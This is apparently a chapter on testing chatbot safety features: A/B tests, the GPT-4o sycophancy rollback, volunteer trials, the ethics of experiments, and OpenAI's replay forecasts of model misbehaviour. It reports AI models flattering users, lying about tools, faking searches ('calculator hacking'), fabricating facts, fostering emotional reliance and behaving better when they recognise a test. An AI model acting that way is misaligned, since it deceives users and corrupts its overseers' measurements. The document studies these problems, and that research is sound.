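An analyst who checks the results every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will often report an effect that doesn't exist. If the feature does nothing, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The usual remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. With five checks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. A company will still want to stop early if the feature is hurting people, and it can reasonably set a looser threshold for harm than for benefit.

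Effects can also change after the first few weeks. Twitter users became more likely with each further prompt to send their reply unchanged, so a short test would probably overstate the lasting effect. At Penda, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% after the company fixed delays in the software and began coaching clinicians to act on the alerts.

To follow such changes, a company can keep a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. If 0.15% of users meet a trigger each week, a 1% holdout on a service with 100 million weekly users would include about 1,500 of them a week, enough to detect a fall in bad responses from 10% to about 8%. Engineers have to keep the old version working for months and give the holdout all the other updates. If the holdout misses those updates, the comparison will gradually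 start to measure their effects too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after it had done well in an A/B test. Within days the company withdrew the update because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

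Before any users saw the update, OpenAI tested it with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

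Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements than to these concerns. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, considers this an easy mistake for researchers to make, because they learn to trust measurements over gut feeling and, with so many measurements, can assume that they cover everything important.

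The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

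The random assignment was sound. As far as anyone can tell, users in the test did like HH more. But the outcome Y in Y(1) − Y(0) was approval, which flattery raises. Randomization makes a comparison fair only for the outcomes that someone measures. Because training had also rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, the test partly measured whether the training had worked.

OpenAI could have used the same test to catch the problem. If graders had scored about 200 conversations from each group for sycophancy, they could have detected a rise from 10% to 20%. But the comparison would have shown only how much worse HH was than the March version it replaced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the March version was also too sycophantic, and the rollback made that version the default again.

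OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that users tire of, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that is bad for them.

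### Trials with recruited volunteers

Researchers can measure more than approval by recruiting volunteers who agree to use an assigned version and answer questions about their lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they responded to users' opinions. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

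By the end, people using the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among those using the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. They found no reduction in the time people spent with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company choosing by preference would therefore have picked the version that left people less satisfied with their social interactions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that sycophantic responses got higher quality ratings and made people more inclined to return, but less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

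OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a longer trial before the GPT-4o episode. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers hadn't randomized usage, so they couldn't tell whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

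*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) randomly selected half of its participants (12,365 French adults in total, according to Fortune, 2026) and asked them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The group that received the request became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. This is much better evidence that heavier use causes harm than a correlation would be. But participants chose their own tools, so the trial can't show which model behaviors were responsible.

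Volunteer trials work best for common behaviors like sycophancy. If 0.15% of users trigger a feature each week, a trial the size of Ibrahim and colleagues' would include about two such people a week. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may also avoid the conversations that a crisis feature is meant for.

### Engagement and monitoring in MATRI

Smaller organizations can also run live tests with ordinary users. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a maternal-health chatbot, also called MATRI, on WhatsApp in India. The chatbot uses a language model to answer questions from medical guidelines, and replies to signs of an emergency with instructions written by experts. Starting on February 27, 2026, the operator randomly assigned new users to MATRI or to its existing question-answering system. The main analysis covered 29,999 users for 14 days after assignment, so early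 and late arrivals were followed for the same length of time. The researchers used 7-day and 30-day windows only to check the result, so they couldn't pick whichever window looked best.

MATRI users sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages each, 1.57 times the existing system's 0.73. These averages include people who sent nothing. Among active users, the averages were 5.32 and 3.59, but that comparison is less reliable because MATRI slightly increased the share of people who became active. MATRI users also described specific symptoms about 1.6 times as often. This matters for a safety feature triggered by symptoms, because the feature itself changes who triggers it. If MATRI had handled or missed more emergencies, part of the reason would be that its users mentioned more symptoms.

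The researchers point out that greater engagement doesn't establish better knowledge, behavior or health, outcomes they plan to study later. The test also compared two whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the emergency instructions.

Staff also reviewed MATRI's conversations every week, looking for missed emergencies, needless alarms and technical faults. Jha and colleagues used these reviews to find and fix recurring problems, not to estimate an error rate. Reviewers changed the procedure as they discovered new kinds of failure, so a rising count of problems could have meant that MATRI was getting worse or that reviewers were getting better at spotting them. They also removed duplicate conversations before reading, which saves time but distorts frequencies, and clinicians hadn't confirmed the risk labels. To compare the two systems, the researchers instead applied the same fixed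 message filter to both groups, along with a classifier that had no information about which system a message came from.

### Designs that give everyone the feature

A company that doesn't want to withhold a feature indefinitely can randomize the order in which people get it. In this stepped-wedge design, it might split users into four random groups and switch on one group each week. In the second week, two groups have the feature and two are still waiting, so the waiting groups provide the baseline. With millions of users, the analyst can simply compare the groups within each week. This assumes that the groups don't influence each other and that people don't change their behavior in anticipation of the feature. When the company can randomize only a few large units, such as countries or schools, the analyst usually also uses the change within each unit over time, with a model such as:

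outcome = unit's usual level + week's effect + τ × (1 if the unit has the feature, otherwise 0)

Here τ is the effect of the feature. The model holds only if each week's events affect all units equally and τ doesn't depend on how long a unit has had the feature. Penda's tool would have violated the second condition, since its effect grew as clinicians received coaching. Once the last group switches, no baseline remains, so the design can't measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear.

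For an optional feature, such as parental alerts, the company can let everyone use it but invite only a random half. Suppose 30% of invited families turn the alerts on, compared with 10% of the others, and some harm occurs in 4.0% of invited families and 4.4% of the others. The invitation led an additional 20% of families to turn the alerts on and lowered the overall rate of harm by 0.4 percentage points. If the invitation affected harm only through the alerts, then the alerts lowered the rate by 0.4/0.20, or 2 percentage points, among the families who turned them on because of the invitation. The estimate doesn't apply to families who would have turned the alerts on anyway or never would.

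The calculation assumes that the invitation affects the outcome only through the alerts, which would be wrong if the invitation itself prompted parents to talk to their children. It also assumes that the invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have used the feature. Because invitations change the behavior of only some people, the test needs many more users than a direct comparison would. When only invited users can turn the feature on, a method from Deng and colleagues can recover much of the lost precision. It cancels out some of the random variation by using data from the invited users who declined. In a real experiment, it cut the variance 60-fold.

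A company can also give everyone the feature but randomly vary its wording. One group might see a helpline number alone, while another sees the number with an offer to help plan the call. This can show which version works better, but not whether either is better than nothing, unless the company already knows one version's effect and can assume that effect hasn't changed.

A company can also vary the detector's threshold. Suppose the helpline message appears at a detector score of 0.7 for one group and 0.8 for the other. Only conversations that score between 0.7 and 0.8 are treated differently, so comparing those conversations across the two groups gives the effect of the message on borderline cases. To apply the result to clearer cases, the company has to assume that the message helps about as much there. The comparison is also valid only if showing the message more often doesn't change how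 people respond to it. In live testing at Penda, setting the threshold too low produced so many alerts that clinicians could begin to ignore them.

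## The ethics of withholding or varying a behavior at random

An A/B test of a crisis feature randomly assigns suicidal users to the new behavior or the old one, usually without telling them about the test. Many people find this wrong. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has argued that the usual alternative, releasing the change to everyone without a test, is worse because it exposes all users to an untested change and the company learns less.

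### Meyer's argument

*Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) considers a company that could give all its users version A or all of them version B. People would accept either decision, and nobody knows which version is better. Meyer argues that if the company gives each version to a random half of its users, every user gets something the company could have given everyone, and no user has reason beforehand to expect a worse result than from a full release. Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion" when people accept the full release but condemn the test.

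*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and a third showed none. The press criticized the experiment, although apparently no one had objected to the earlier software, which had no messages either. Students who saw the messages attempted fewer problems, a harm Pearson might never have discovered if it had added them for everyone without a test.

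Chatbots already change constantly for their users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users before launching it to hundreds of millions.

A randomized test can expose far fewer people to a harmful feature than a full release would. Take a service with 100 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 150,000, trigger a crisis feature. Suppose the feature raises the share of those users who get a bad response from 10% to 15%. A full release would cause about 7,500 extra bad responses a week. A week-long test with 500,000 users in each group would cause about 38 and would probably reveal the problem.

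But Meyer's argument leaves out the harm the same test does by delaying a feature that works. Almost everyone waits a week for the feature, and if it cuts the share from 10% to 5%, about 7,500 of them get a bad response that an immediate release would have prevented. The company could reduce that number to about 38 by releasing the feature to everyone except a control group, but then a harmful feature would reach nearly everyone. The better choice depends on how likely the feature is to help.

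Under the principle of equipoise, medical researchers may assign patients to treatments at random while experts are uncertain which treatment is better, because then no patient gets one known to be inferior. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty has to exist in the expert community as a whole, so a doctor with a hunch can still take part in a trial if informed colleagues disagree. By the same standard, engineers who believe in a feature they built can still test it fairly, but they can't keep withholding it once the evidence has settled the question.

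### How far the objections reach

The objections to testing apply very differently depending on the feature. Examples include an alert that tells parents when a teenager seems suicidal, whose effects nobody knows; an instruction never to give suicidal users details of lethal methods, which has strong evidence behind it; and a choice between two wordings of a helpline message.

Critics object that the control group goes without something the company believes protects people. This should rule out withholding the instruction on lethal methods. Making lethal methods harder to obtain is among the best-supported measures in suicide prevention, so experts are not in equipoise about whether it helps. They might still disagree about whether a blunt refusal drives people to a search engine, and a company could randomize between two ways of refusing. For the parental alert, the objection assumes that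 the alert protects teenagers, which is what the test is meant to find out. An alert may bring help, but it may also expose a teenager to a violent parent or teach teenagers to stop confiding in the chatbot. Testing two helpline wordings withholds very little, because everyone gets the number.

Another objection is that users never agreed to the specific test. Meyer replies that they never agreed to the specific release either. This is a good answer for the wording of a helpline message, which a company may change without asking, but a poor one for the parental alert, which discloses private conversations. Families need to know about the alert in advance whether or not anyone randomizes it. A test may also involve reading more conversations than usual or asking about someone's health, which a plain release would not. Many people want consent even when the risks are small. *Patients' beliefs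 regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* cites U.S. and Spanish data in which a majority of the public favored written consent for low-risk medical trials.

Minors and people in crisis are less able to protect themselves in a test, because they may not notice a bad response or think to switch products. But a full release reaches them too, and if companies always excluded them from tests, the features meant for them would be the least tested. Their vulnerability is a better reason to monitor a test closely and be quick to stop it than to not run one.

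The company's commercial interest is a problem even when the test compares two wordings of a helpline message, where the other objections are weakest. A company that measured only engagement could choose the wording that keeps people talking to the chatbot over the one that leads more of them to call the helpline. Meyer's argument relies on the test showing which version is better for users, and OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update failed to show that.

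Randomization also treats people in the same situation differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen poor households, which some people in the control groups saw as unfair. Chatbot users rarely know what others are getting, so any resentment would probably come when they found out. A stepped-wedge rollout reduces the unfairness because everyone eventually gets the feature.

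### Facebook and Reddit

In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. For one week they had randomly assigned about 700,000 Facebook users to see slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language or no change in their feeds, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. When a feed became more positive or negative, the user's own posts shifted slightly in the same direction.

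The public reaction was fierce. *PNAS*, which had published the experiment, added an expression of concern about whether users had given informed consent and been able to opt out. The journal also noted that federal consent rules did not bind Facebook as a private company. In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn recalled that several companies stopped running experiments with academics.

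Simonsohn thinks people disliked what Facebook did to its users, and would have disliked it even more if Facebook had promoted sad posts to everyone. Meyer and colleagues see this as an example of the A/B illusion, because Facebook had always selected what people saw without knowing how it affected them. Both points have merit, but Facebook's ordinary feeds were not designed to test whether sad posts make people sadder. An AI company would invite the same criticism if it gave some users a colder chatbot to see how they coped.

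The second experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post about 1,700 comments there. The accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The version that tailored its arguments to the user had the highest success rate, 18%, The Decoder reported.

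The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. The researchers had manually reviewed each comment for harm. They argued that a study with consent could not show how people behave when unaware of attempts to persuade them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

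The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

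Meyer's argument would not have justified this experiment, because it requires both versions to be acceptable as general policies. Nobody thought it would be acceptable to fill the whole forum with bots posing as rape victims. The researchers also had an alternative, since the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The experiment also harmed the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether its members could still trust that they were talking to people.

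### What people object to

Several research groups have tried to separate dislike of experiments from dislike of the options they compare. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people each read about one decision by a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow safety precautions. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, printing the precautions on ID badges scored 3.93 and displaying them on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored 2.74. Later studies with health care providers found the same pattern.

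People's explanations were inconsistent. In four studies where researchers coded the comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about a lack of consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy did, although nobody in those stories had consented either.

The next table shows the share of people who rated each decision inappropriate in seven other scenarios. The last column sums the objections to A and B and is not in the original results.

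| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Health worker recruitment | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Poverty alleviation | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
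| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

The experiment drew the most objections every time, but rarely more than the two policies combined. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain why this matters with the example of two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a random dessert even if none of them mind randomization, so the fair comparison is between the experiment and the option each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated the missing ratings, using new data on the correlation between people's ratings of the two policies. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the policies people liked least scored 3.44, which is no sign of aversion to experiments.

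*Critical Condition* (2020) reports six studies in which the same three researchers found that people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When people found a policy unacceptable, they also found an experiment that included it unacceptable, but less so than the policy itself.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average rating people gave the policy they liked less. Across the scenarios, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy. While 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

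Dietvorst and colleagues had warned that such a design would not fix another problem. Participants can infer things from a story about an experiment that they would not infer from a story about a policy, such as a doctor's uncertainty about which drug to prescribe. That may explain some of the objections in the medical scenarios. It explains less of the aversion that Heck and colleagues still found in the scenarios about genetic testing and retirement plans, which the critics had considered fairer tests.

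Attempts to replicate the effect have not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven replications with 5,200 people. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact replication reproduced the original result. The other six changed the wording, response options, countries and recruitment platforms. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) objects that the replications changed too much at once to show what made the effect disappear, and that the effect still appeared on some measures.

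Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated an experiment below both of the options it compared. Aversion was lowest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that experts did not already know what worked.

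People's moral judgments also predict their choices poorly. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a program should encourage low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% judged an experiment the morally best option. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts and practitioners.

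A company should therefore expect a substantial minority to dislike almost any experiment, and far more people to object if one of the versions is unacceptable in itself. None of these studies included questions about suicidal users or children, and an experiment can be wrong even if people approve of it. But fear of objections can affect what organizations do. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to launch programs on a large scale, despite their uncertain effects, than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them.

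### Rules and undisclosed tests

Chatbot users typically accept general terms that let the company change the service and use data to improve it, which is much weaker than consenting to a particular experiment. In the United States, the federal rules on human-subjects research, known as the Common Rule, mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts. A company testing its own product therefore usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval or specific consent, although laws on privacy, negligence and deceptive business practices still apply.

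Hospitals have some of the same freedom. They can often classify a comparison of two ordinary practices as quality improvement, which falls outside the research rules. Vogt and colleagues note that review boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials if requiring it would make the trial impracticable. An independent board makes that decision for these trials, but at a company the people who want the results may make it themselves.

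In March 2026, some programmers objected to what appeared to be an undisclosed A/B test in Claude Code. One complaint was that a test should not make a tool much less effective for the people assigned to it. Another was that silent variation ruins customers' own research, because an organization that finds Claude Code unhelpful can't tell whether its staff were using a degraded version. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes wider complaints a month later about a perceived decline in Claude's performance. That dispute was not about a randomized test, so avoiding tests would not protect a company from complaints about unexplained changes.

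### What safeguards cost

The most direct way to get consent is to test only on volunteers, as OpenAI has promised to do for some models. Randomizing among volunteers still gives a fair comparison, but the result applies only to the kind of people who volunteer. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join and more likely to drop out. People in crisis may also be unlikely to sign up, and a test of a parental alert would mostly attract families who already talk openly. If volunteers triggered a crisis feature half as often as other users, a test that normally needs 290,000 users per group would need 580,000.

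A company could also randomize first and then ask only the users assigned to the new feature whether they want it. Everyone else gets the usual service. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found broad public approval for this design in medicine, though the scenarios involved a common food supplement and people were less comfortable with more emotional situations. The analyst compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If half accept, the test needs roughly four times as many users as it would if everyone accepted. The control group hasn't consented to having its data used in the comparison, so the company needs separate permission for that.

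Excluding people at high risk from a test protects them from being assigned a bad version, but it can also exclude the people the feature was built for. A test of a suicide-prevention feature that left out everyone in immediate danger would measure its effect only on milder cases, and the company would still have to decide which version to give the people it left out. Exclusion also depends on detecting who is at high risk, and a detector with 90% sensitivity would miss a tenth of those people and leave them in the test.

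Stopping rules can limit harm without changing who takes part, but they need an outcome common enough to act on. A rule based on one-in-a-million harms would almost never stop a test, so the company has to use a more frequent warning sign, such as bad responses to crisis messages. Tests that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect that stopped them, because results often cross the threshold partly by chance. That exaggeration is acceptable when the test was harmful, as long as nobody treats the estimate as precise.

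Independent review reduces a study's validity only slightly, unless the reviewers require consent from everyone. It can make the result more credible if the company has to commit in advance to measuring an outcome that matters to users and to how it will act on the result. Such review is the best available check on commercial interest, but it works only if the reviewers can block a study. In Zurich, the committee identified the main problems beforehand, and the researchers went ahead anyway.

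Telling people afterward preserves their natural behavior during the test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing people when telling them in advance might distort an experiment. But a debriefing can't undo harm, and for a crisis feature it can cause harm. Telling someone that they were in the control group also reveals that a system classified them as suicidal, and anyone who shares their account might read the message. A company could instead publish a general account of each test when it ends, including the versions, dates and results. Users would then know that tests happen, which may make some of them more guarded in the conversations measured in the next test.

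## Replaying real conversations and running features silently

A company can compare two versions of a model without assigning users to either by replaying real conversations. It takes the opening of a past conversation and has each version write the next response. Users never see these responses, so engineers can test a crisis feature on thousands of real crisis conversations without withholding help from anyone. However, the company can't learn how users would react to the responses.

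### How OpenAI simulates a release

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method and test its forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Suppose model X is about to replace model Y. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and deletes everything after each one. X then writes the next response, in a setup that resembles the live product. An automated audit searches X's responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. Next, the team freezes the instructions for its language-model graders and uses them to measure how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. These rates are the team's forecasts for X after release. If the company releases X, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with X to check the forecasts.

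Write r(X→Y) for the share of responses that show some behavior when X answers openings from conversations with Y, and r(X) for the share after X's release. The forecast is simply that the two will match:

r(X) ≈ r(X→Y)

The team tracked 20 behaviors, ranging from unsafe help with self-harm to false claims of having finished a task. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team committed to its forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

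### How accurate the forecasts were

Replay was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. The team compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts" that earlier models had handled badly. In the 13 cases where both methods could make a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

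Challenging prompts can show whether a model still fails where earlier ones did, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The prompts can also be too easy for a particular behavior. Three of the six wrong forecasts made from them concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction.

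Forecasting exact rates is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
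|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. For a company building features for vulnerable users, the error on emotional reliance is more worrying, because replay predicted that the model would encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot slightly less often, and the rate more than doubled.

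Someone who had predicted that every behavior would stay at its GPT-5.2 rate would have done about as well overall. To compare the two sets of forecasts, the team used a score that penalizes a forecast for making the real outcome surprising. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N responses turn out to show the behavior, then

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Replay scored better than the "nothing changes" forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. If replay had no advantage, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

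That average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. If it excluded fabricated facts, replay would have scored better than assuming no change. Replay also beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. A company can't tell in advance which behaviors will change by accident, so it can't use replay for those and assume no change for the rest. But it builds a behavioral feature to change something, and assuming no change doesn't help predict how large the intended change will be.

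The team preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning that it filed them publicly before seeing the outcomes, but the published results use a set filed after the model's release. The team filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed the second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the second set to the results, but anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first. OpenAI's announcement calls the predictions preregistered without mentioning the update.

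After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors that had both favored replay. In the comparison of exact rates with those from challenging prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues therefore don't treat replay's advantage in this comparison as confirmed.

### Imperfect simulation and changed prompts

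A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own conversations after release. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first bracket compares simulated GPT-5.4 with real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error from imperfect simulation. The second changes only the source of the openings, so it measures the error from changed prompts. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast right by luck. This would happen if the simulation doubled a rate and the older openings halved it.

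Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Changes in the prompts mattered less, but rates also drifted from week to week under a single model, so using more recent conversation openings would probably have helped.

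This is encouraging, because fixing a simulation is easier than predicting what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and the team measured GPT-5.4's behavior only from one to three weeks after release. The team warns against assuming the forecasts would stay accurate if a model gained major new abilities. A feature that people notice, such as an alert to parents, could change what users write much more than the switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did.

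The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that auditing a simulated release would have revealed it beforehand. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because the audit has succeeded only once, with a fairly common behavior.

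### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends requests over the internet. The original files may have changed since, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. To get around this, OpenAI has a second language model invent plausible results for each of the agent's actions.

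The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the invented results more realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still detect differences.

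GPT-5.4's simulated misbehavior rates on these tasks were also close to its real rates. OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the model knows it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI acknowledges that this problem, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced alignment test results. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem because real people wrote their openings.

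Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognized the conventional tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

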